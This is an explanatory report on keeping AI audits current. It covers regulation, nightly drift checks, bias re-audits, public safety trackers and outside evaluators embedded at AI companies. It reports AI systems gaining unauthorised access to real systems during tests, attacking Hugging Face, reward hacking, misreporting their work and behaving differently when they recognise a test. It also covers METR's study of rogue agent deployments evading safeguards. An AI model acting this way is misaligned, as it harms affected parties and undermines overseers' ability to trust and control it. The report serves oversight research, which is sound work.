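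Events in 2026 exposed a weakness in checks done just before deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so they paused access and built new tests from those failures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. The company was also preparing another version of its framework.

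OpenAI now wants some checks to come earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, even for models that never go on sale. OpenAI describes full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as an aspiration, and is still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

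The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The third version, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally. Later versions of the same model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This rule covers updates that a compute trigger would miss, but Google DeepMind has to decide which improvements are material.

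All three companies therefore started with a number that an outsider could in principle check, though they chose different numbers (two, four and six). Their present rules suit modern training better, because so much improvement now comes after pretraining, but they also leave more to the companies' judgement. An outsider who knew a model's effective compute could tell whether it had quadrupled, but couldn't easily prove that a company was wrong to call the model only slightly more capable.

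### A month's delay in practice

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. The 30-day gap is the longest its policy allows. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, comments that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

During those 30 days, Opus 5 came out on 24 July (Willison, 2026), so the newest model on sale when the report appeared was outside its guaranteed scope. In the same period, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), and the AI Security Institute reported the separate incident in its own testing on 4 August.

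Readers can expect a Risk Report to be complete up to its coverage date. It may also include later events, but Anthropic doesn't promise to cover them completely. In the August report, recent security incidents contributed to a rise in the rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from very low to low.

The report also gets older until the next one replaces it. If the next report comes six months later with the same 30-day gap, readers will by then be relying on evidence about 213 days old. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow about threefold in that period. Reports every three months would limit the age to about 121 days and the growth to 1.9-fold. An outside opinion takes longer to appear than the report itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October,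 97 days after the coverage date.

But slow discovery was a bigger problem than slow publication. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, an internal software setting accidentally switched off the filters that stop Claude from giving out dangerous biological information. This affected about 50,000 outside contractors. According to 吕, normal monitoring missed the problem for nearly a year because the same setting switched off logging. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

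Anthropic published a risk assessment in February, while the filters were still off, and downgraded the assessment's verdict in August. A date trigger had prompted the February report as intended, but the report was wrong on this point because nobody had compared the documented safeguards with those in use.

The incidents during hacking tests followed a similar pattern. According to a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, the earliest one Anthropic had described to him happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. An incident can trigger a review only once somebody knows about it.

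### What the law requires

Laws use the same four triggers, and they use compute mainly to decide which models to cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

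The Act doesn't set a date for repeating the evaluations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more detailed rules, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has to update its safety report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it has to finish a full risk assessment before customers get the new version.

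The code also requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. There are exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. This combination of a deadline and a duty to respond to material changes is close to what Brundage and colleagues want, but like their proposal, the code gives no numerical threshold for a material change.

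California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

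SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide when a modification is substantial, so the companies define this part of the trigger themselves. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and developers only have to disclose to what extent they used third parties.

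New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference in timing is that developers must report safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

All of these laws would work less well for models that learn from their users. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that training compute becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones while in use.

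Deciding who should order a new audit would also be harder. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent probably couldn't detect the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, may not know it happened. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, which raises privacy concerns, or for limits on how developers let their models change.

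### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrains the software in a medical device every month can't wait for a new approval each time. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in December 2024.

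A plan has three parts. The company first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays so that it works with a new type of scanner. It then sets out a protocol, which covers the new data, the retraining method, the tests each version must pass and how the update will reach hospitals. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. The company can make any update that follows the approved plan without a new submission. Other significant changes do need one, and the company can't use a plan to give the device a different purpose.

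Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. But when a system keeps learning after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The Act originally scheduled its high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

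The article applies to high-risk systems and doesn't exempt frontier models from the separate duties on general-purpose AI. It could still serve as a template for auditing them, though it would be harder to apply. An X-ray program does one task, so a company can list the ways it might improve and test each one, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might learn to do. If the plan names only a few abilities, most real changes fall outside it, and if it allows any improvement in general usefulness, the approval covers almost everything and gives the public very little information.

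The plan could list limits instead of abilities. Suppose a company wants to update a coding assistant every night. Auditors could approve this on condition that the assistant gets no new tools, refuses at least 98% of a set of harmful requests, and stays below a fixed score on hacking tests. The company would keep every version so that it could go back to an earlier one. If an update broke any of these limits, the approval would be suspended and auditors would examine the system again.

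Such a plan could work for risks that somebody has thought of and knows how to test for, but it would do less about other risks. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits would probably have stayed within all of these limits, and an unexpected dangerous skill could too.

These gaps add up over many updates. Suppose each nightly update has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious problem that none of the listed tests can detect. The chance of at least one such problem after n updates is

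1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each daily update has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing an unlisted problem, the chance that at least one has appeared after a year is about 31%. To keep that chance below 5%, auditors would have to look for unlisted problems at least every 51 updates, or about every seven weeks. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and auditors would have trouble estimating the real one because their tests don't find these problems. A cautious auditor would therefore approve the first plan for only a short period and extend it only if open-ended examinations kept finding nothing new.

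Advance approval is most promising for frequent, small updates to a system whose tools and users stay the same. It would save auditors from repeating a full examination every night. It is a poor fit for a new base model, because the limits and tests in the old plan came from experience with a weaker system.

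## Automated checks on deployed models

If auditors approve nightly updates on condition that a model stays within set limits, someone has to check the model against those limits every night, and software can do most of the checking. Gomez and colleagues list continuous auditing as one alternative to annual or quarterly reviews. They note that assurance about a model weakens as people find new ways around its safeguards, so an old result can become too optimistic even if the model stays the same.

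### A nightly check, step by step

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that auditors examined in January. Every night, software could start the following routine:

1. **Record the version.** The software stores the model name it asked for, the name the server reports back, the system prompt, the tools, the safety settings and the date.
2. **Confirm that the served model is the audited one.** Staff who hold the weights can compute a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file. Outsiders can't see the file, so they compare the model's answers with those it gave in January.
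3. **Run a fixed test set.** The questions, settings and number of attempts stay the same, because otherwise a new score could come from the test instead of the model.
4. **Compare the results with a baseline.** The baseline is the January score, measured several times to show how much it varies when nothing has changed.
5. **Review samples of real use.** A second AI model reads records of what the assistant did for customers and picks out suspicious cases for people to check.
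6. **Raise an alert.** The software notifies a named person when a result crosses a threshold that the auditors chose beforehand.
7. **Start a human audit.** People work out what changed and whether the January conclusions still hold. Meanwhile the company can go back to the previous version.

Test questions have to reach the model by the same route as customers' questions. Anthropic's biology filters were off for outside contractors for almost a year. A nightly test of the public chatbot would have missed this, but sending a few questions that the filters should block from a contractor's account each night would probably have exposed the fault within a day.

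Automated checks suit a product that is the same for everyone. If an assistant learns separately for each customer, the software would have to test every copy, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want to forecast behaviour instead.

### How a fingerprint reveals a change

A statistical fingerprint is a record of how often a model gives each possible answer to certain questions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of whether the model has changed. But over hundreds of answers, the proportions should stay roughly constant as long as the model and its settings do. The most useful questions are those with several answers the model is about equally likely to give, since a small change in the weights can then shift the proportions noticeably.

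Suppose the audited assistant, when asked to choose between two equally good names for a variable, picks the first one 60% of the time. Each night the software asks 600 times. The share varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. A simple rule is to raise an alert when one night's share is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, which means below 54% or above 66%. This rule causes about one false alarm a year.

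Suppose the provider makes a change that lowers the true share to 58%. Each night's result then has about a 2% chance of falling below 54%, so the alert takes around six weeks to trigger on average.

A method called the cumulative sum is much quicker because it adds up small differences. Each night the software takes the shortfall from 60%, subtracts one point to allow for chance, and adds the rest to a running total that can't go below zero. If xₜ is the share on night t in per cent, the total is

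Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 60 − xₜ − 1).

If the first four nights after the change give 57%, 59%, 56% and 58%, the total goes to 2, 2, 5 and 6. None of these nights would have set off the simple rule. If the alert is set at 10, the method detects the change after about ten nights on average. A second total can detect rises in the same way, and the two together still cause slightly fewer false alarms than the simple rule.

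A full fingerprint uses many questions, some with more than two possible answers. The usual way to compare these is the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the number of times the model gave an answer today and E is the number expected from the baseline. A large value means that the answers have shifted more than chance would explain.

A fingerprint can't show what caused the shift. The provider may have replaced the model, added a safety filter or only moved it to different hardware. An unchanged fingerprint doesn't prove that the model is the same either, because a little extra training on hacking might not affect how the model names variables. Fingerprints are good for deciding when to look more closely, but auditors still need to directly test the abilities they are worried about.

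### How evidence expired for provider-served models

*Auditing a Moving Target*, by Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich, shows what happens when an audit is repeated a year later. Facchini prompted language models to act as investors. Given a short start-up pitch, each model returned a decision on whether to invest and an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, giving 216 founder profiles. Facchini tested each profile 25 times on every model, for 5,400 requests per model.

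The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. Facchini ran a second round in September 2026 on whatever was still available, the four successors and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A third round five weeks later repeated the test and added five more pitches. The three rounds totaled 248,400 requests.

In all 16 runs on the original pitch, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua got more money than founders from less famous universities. But the size of this premium changed, and three of the four original models were no longer available for a repeat test.

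| Model tested in 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Successor tested in 2026 | Successor's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still served, with shutdown set for January 2027 | €16,950 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host withdrew it from the service Facchini used in May 2026 | €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €75,055 |
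| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | €24,084 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 |

Of the changes in the premium between a model and its successor, only DeepSeek's passed the strictest correction for chance. Its premium also shifted from how much founders received towards whether they were funded at all. Among funded founders, the gap in the average amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in the chance of getting funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An automated check that tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have shown a large improvement.

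GPT-4.1 is the most useful case for auditors because Facchini tested it under the same name each time, that of a dated version OpenAI offers as fixed. Facchini measured the premium as an effect size, the gap between the two groups divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. It was 0.47 in September 2025, 0.37 a year later and 0.38 five weeks after that. With 5,400 requests per run, each effect size has a standard error of about 0.027 (roughly 2/√N for N requests), and the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.038. The fall of 0.10 over a year is therefore larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference of 0.01 over five weeks isn't. With 500 requests per run, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.13, too large to distinguish the same fall from chance.

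Other preferences also shifted, including a premium for French names over white American ones, which fell from 0.30 to zero. No single change held up when Facchini allowed for the small number of names (36), but the nine measured effects together did differ between the two years. This weakens the evidence for any claim about how the model treats French founders in general, but it matters less for a fingerprint, which only tests whether the model answers the same prompts differently.

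Facchini distinguishes two causes of such changes. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example with a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces the model or removes it. We can't tell from the GPT-4.1 results which of these happened, partly because the 2025 records don't include the name that the server reported. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of the same model. Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service in July 2026 with the same weights and a new filter.

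Some models also varied without any known cause. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. If the baseline were only one run, ordinary variation like this would look like a change in the model.

Customers can't count on a warning before a model is retired, because the notice providers promise ranges from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months for their standard models, but each gave about three months for the model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, though the company gave no reason in this case. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8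 Flash and announced this in a changelog. Facchini's audit of the older model was 24 days old at the time, whereas New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that rely on a provider's model:

- Use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request.
- Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit.
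- Check the decision itself as well as the amount, since a bias can move from one to the other.
- Keep a record of the audit's own prompts, versions and scoring rules, so that a change in the measurement doesn't look like a change in the model.

These would work for safety tests as well. Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models for properties that persist from one to the next, but this transfers less well. A preference for famous universities probably comes from data that all the developers use, whereas a new hacking skill may first appear in one version, and audits of earlier versions would not detect it.

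### What a public tracker can show

Most customers can't afford to run thousands of tests on every new model, but they can look up somebody else's results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, publishes scores on 17 sets of safety tests and has reports on 78 models. The company runs the tests on each new release and keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data.

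One set of checks measures reward hacking, which means getting a good result by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

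A tracker like this is most informative about changes from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. Even if the standard error for Opus 5 is twice that, the 10-point fall is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is far too small to distinguish from chance.

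Customers can also use the results to assess a switch they didn't ask for. After 8 October, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to the model that came last in Gray Swan's cheating test. Testing 3.7 Flash on the same scenarios would show whether its replacement performs worse.

A score from the week of release doesn't cover the tools that customers add, and it can't reveal changes the provider later makes to the model under the same name. To detect those changes, somebody has to rerun the tests on the old model, as Facchini did with GPT-4.1. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

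Different tests can give different cheating rates for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from another cheating benchmark, on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the two models tied at 4.1%. A company that wants to know how often an agent will cheat on the company's tasks would do better to build a few tests from those tasks than to rely on either benchmark.

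### What fixed tests miss

A fixed test set finds changes only in what it measures. If every question is about hacking or biology, a model that has become extremely good at manipulating people will keep passing.

Outsiders can help widen the tests. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to get round models' safeguards, and it uses the successful attacks in its own testing. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The competitions are good for discovering new attacks, but participants look for ways to cause harms that somebody has already listed.

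Results from new questions also can't be compared with the old baseline. To preserve the comparison, auditors can run both the old and new question sets on the audited model and its replacement. They have to do this while the older model is still available, and Facchini lost access to three out of four models within a year.

### Models that respond to the examiner

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently for the person who runs it. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out that some coding tools put the user's email address into the model's input, and that models can recognise some authors from writing style alone.

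The researchers varied who the user appeared to be but kept the tasks the same. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models could report less confidence in their own behaviour, reason more often and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to notice.

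An auditor working under a familiar name might find a model's safeguards weaker than a stranger would. Auditors could estimate the difference by running part of the test set from ordinary customer accounts.

A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, because recognising one can change how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

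Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to find out how common evaluation awareness is. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of it at a rate of 0.8%, but signs in the model's internal activity at a rate of 6.5%.

The effect can also make models look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its results a long way in opposite directions.

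peralice found a large effect from one added sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one test fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the sentence also gave a hint about the purpose of the test. peralice describes the work as very tentative.

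The main difficulty for automated checks is that evaluation awareness changes between model versions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for the share of test transcripts in which a model recognised the test and let this affect a substantive choice: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the changes in those choices.

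This could produce an improvement that exists only in the tests. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of ordinary tasks but only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 32% of tests, its measured cheating rate is

0.68 × 30% + 0.32 × 5% = 22%.

If the next version behaves exactly the same way but recognises 43% of tests, its measured rate is about 19%. A nightly check or a public tracker would show an improvement, although customers would see none. The 30% and 5% rates are invented. With a model like those in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the error could go the other way.

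Apollo Research thinks evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers should assume that evaluation awareness is always present. It wants evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, and to any tool the developer uses to suppress this awareness. Anthropic used such a tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Most companies that buy a model lack this access, so their own checks can't correct for evaluation awareness.

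### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testing environments therefore "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Records of real work are the obvious place to start, because they involve real customers and real consequences.

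Rare problems require very large samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, auditors need to check about 300,000 conversations. A person who read 200 a day would need more than four years, so software has to do the first reading.

Such software is useful but still unreliable. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports on a test of AI reviewers that Meta released in October. It contains 169 records of AI agents doing research, all with some cheating in them. A typical record is over a million characters long and has a single dishonest command among hundreds of honest ones. The reviewers had to find the exact command. Their score, F1, combines precision P (the share of flagged commands that really were cheating) and recall R (the share of cheating commands found):

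F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed about a third of the cheating, and about a third of its flags were false. In ordinary use, most records contain no cheating, so a larger share of its flags would be false.

Government testers check their automated monitors against human judgment. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. It still treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating before reporting it. If a monitor finds three quarters of the known cases and staff confirm cheating in 3% of records, the true rate is probably nearer 4%, provided the known cases are typical.

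People can be misled too. Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first thought a grading program had wrongly flagged the model. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the model's code.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, has a more basic objection to relying on human review of random samples of real use. He told Krywko that such samples don't "let you anticipate new problems before they happen". That limit may be acceptable for a loophole in a coding task, since the company can correct the model after the first few cases, but not for help with a biological weapon, where the first case in the sample could be a real attack. A staged test can put the model in a situation that no customer has created yet.

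Auditors can use each method to correct the other. Real use shows whether the tests are realistic, and auditors can turn new kinds of failure found there into tests for the next version. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. But this comparison requires real cases, which everyone hopes will never exist for the most dangerous situations.

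## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A developer's staff often use a model long before its release, and some of the most serious risks may arise then. Records of customers' use don't cover this period. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting teams of outside evaluators work on their premises, where the evaluators can examine models, training records and safety practices that outsiders had rarely seen.

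### Why a test just before release can come too late

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early checkpoints of its models before release since GPT-4. The tests it arranged for GPT-5 covered hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, among other things. Such tests can help a company decide whether to release a model to customers, but they can't prevent harm that the model does while the company is still training it.

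Apollo Research supports this argument with the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, the version that outsiders usually received. By the time they could have tested that version, the attack would already have happened.

Apollo also gives three general reasons for not relying on final-checkpoint tests. First, a misaligned model could do serious damage during internal use, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and an evaluator can't learn that from a copy of the model. Third, evaluation awareness makes a model's behaviour in tests an unreliable guide.

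Suppose a company's staff start using a model 90 days before release, and outside evaluators report on the final checkpoint on release day. If the model misbehaved from the start, nobody outside the company would find out for 90 days. Outside evaluators would never test an internal-only model like Anthropic's Model 2, because it has no release day.

Apollo argues convincingly about when outsiders need access, but doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access as any outsider would get, and didn't prevent it. At Anthropic, an incident in April went unnoticed for about three months. Outsiders help only if they look where staff haven't, or are more willing to report what they find. Testing the final checkpoint is also still the obvious way to find out whether customers could misuse the version on sale.

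### GovAI's seven design questions

GovAI uses the term "embedded assessment" for an arrangement that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It identifies seven matters that the two sides have to settle, which roughly amount to these questions:

- **Scope:** which risks, models and practices do the evaluators examine?
- **Information gathering:** what can they read and run, and whom can they interview?
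- **Duration:** how long do they stay?
- **Timing:** at what point in a model's development do they begin?
- **Terms of engagement:** who pays them, who chooses the staff and what must they keep secret?
- **Disclosure:** what can they publish, and what can the company remove?
- **Escalation:** where can they take a serious concern if the company doesn't act on it?

GovAI wants developers to begin now with at least three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. It argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security controls, since they can study sensitive material without taking it away.

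Continuous assessment would shorten the detection delay much more for the company than for the public. Suppose embedded evaluators notice a risky change after a week on average, and tell the company at once. They also publish a report every 91 days, and each takes 30 days to write and clear for publication. The public then learns of the change after an average of

7 + 91/2 + 30 ≈ 83 days.

That is hardly better than the 88 days for a quarterly six-week audit. Evaluators therefore need someone else they can tell before the next report is due if the company ignores a warning.

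### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators are supposed to study the unpublished material on the public's behalf and report their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks.

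The six METR evaluators at Anthropic have company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

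Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic wants all its evaluators to be expert and independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI gives each assessor the access that a particular assessment needs, rather than general employee-like access. This can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. The table compares the four agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

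| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Nearly the same tools and systems as the company's risk team | No company veto, but some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control; four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
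| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
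| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal activity, analysed with Goodfire's software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research will investigate whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no subversion during internal use would be weak evidence that the model had never attempted it.

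Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or a log that shows the gap to publish that. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

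Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff can request more access as they work, and Transluce will publish their requests and whether OpenAI agreed. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

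The committee will receive Transluce's full report, but the public won't see any results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. Outsiders can't otherwise examine those models, so this removes much of the public benefit of embedding. If Transluce found a serious problem in one of them, it couldn't publish the finding until OpenAI released the model or changed the terms.

These visits are also short. Transluce's lasts six weeks from early December, and a more complete assessment should follow in early 2027. Major releases come about 110 days apart, so a six-week visit at a random time has roughly a 38% chance of including a release. Apollo's four-month visit would normally include at least one, but neither visit is continuous assessment in GovAI's sense.

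### An assessment of companies instead of releases

METR had already tried an approach that doesn't depend on release dates. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies. Between 16 February and 16 March, each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also provided private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

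METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (which harmful actions they are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). The evidence included METR's own tests, information from the companies and the results of an exercise inside Anthropic.

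METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

This design covers a model like Model 2 whether or not the company ever sells it, but its evidence still goes out of date. The report came out about two months after the assessment window closed, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview during that time. METR predicted rapid change, which would make its finding less useful with each month that passed.

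### What outsiders learned from private evidence

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new arrangement, so they didn't have employee-like access. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

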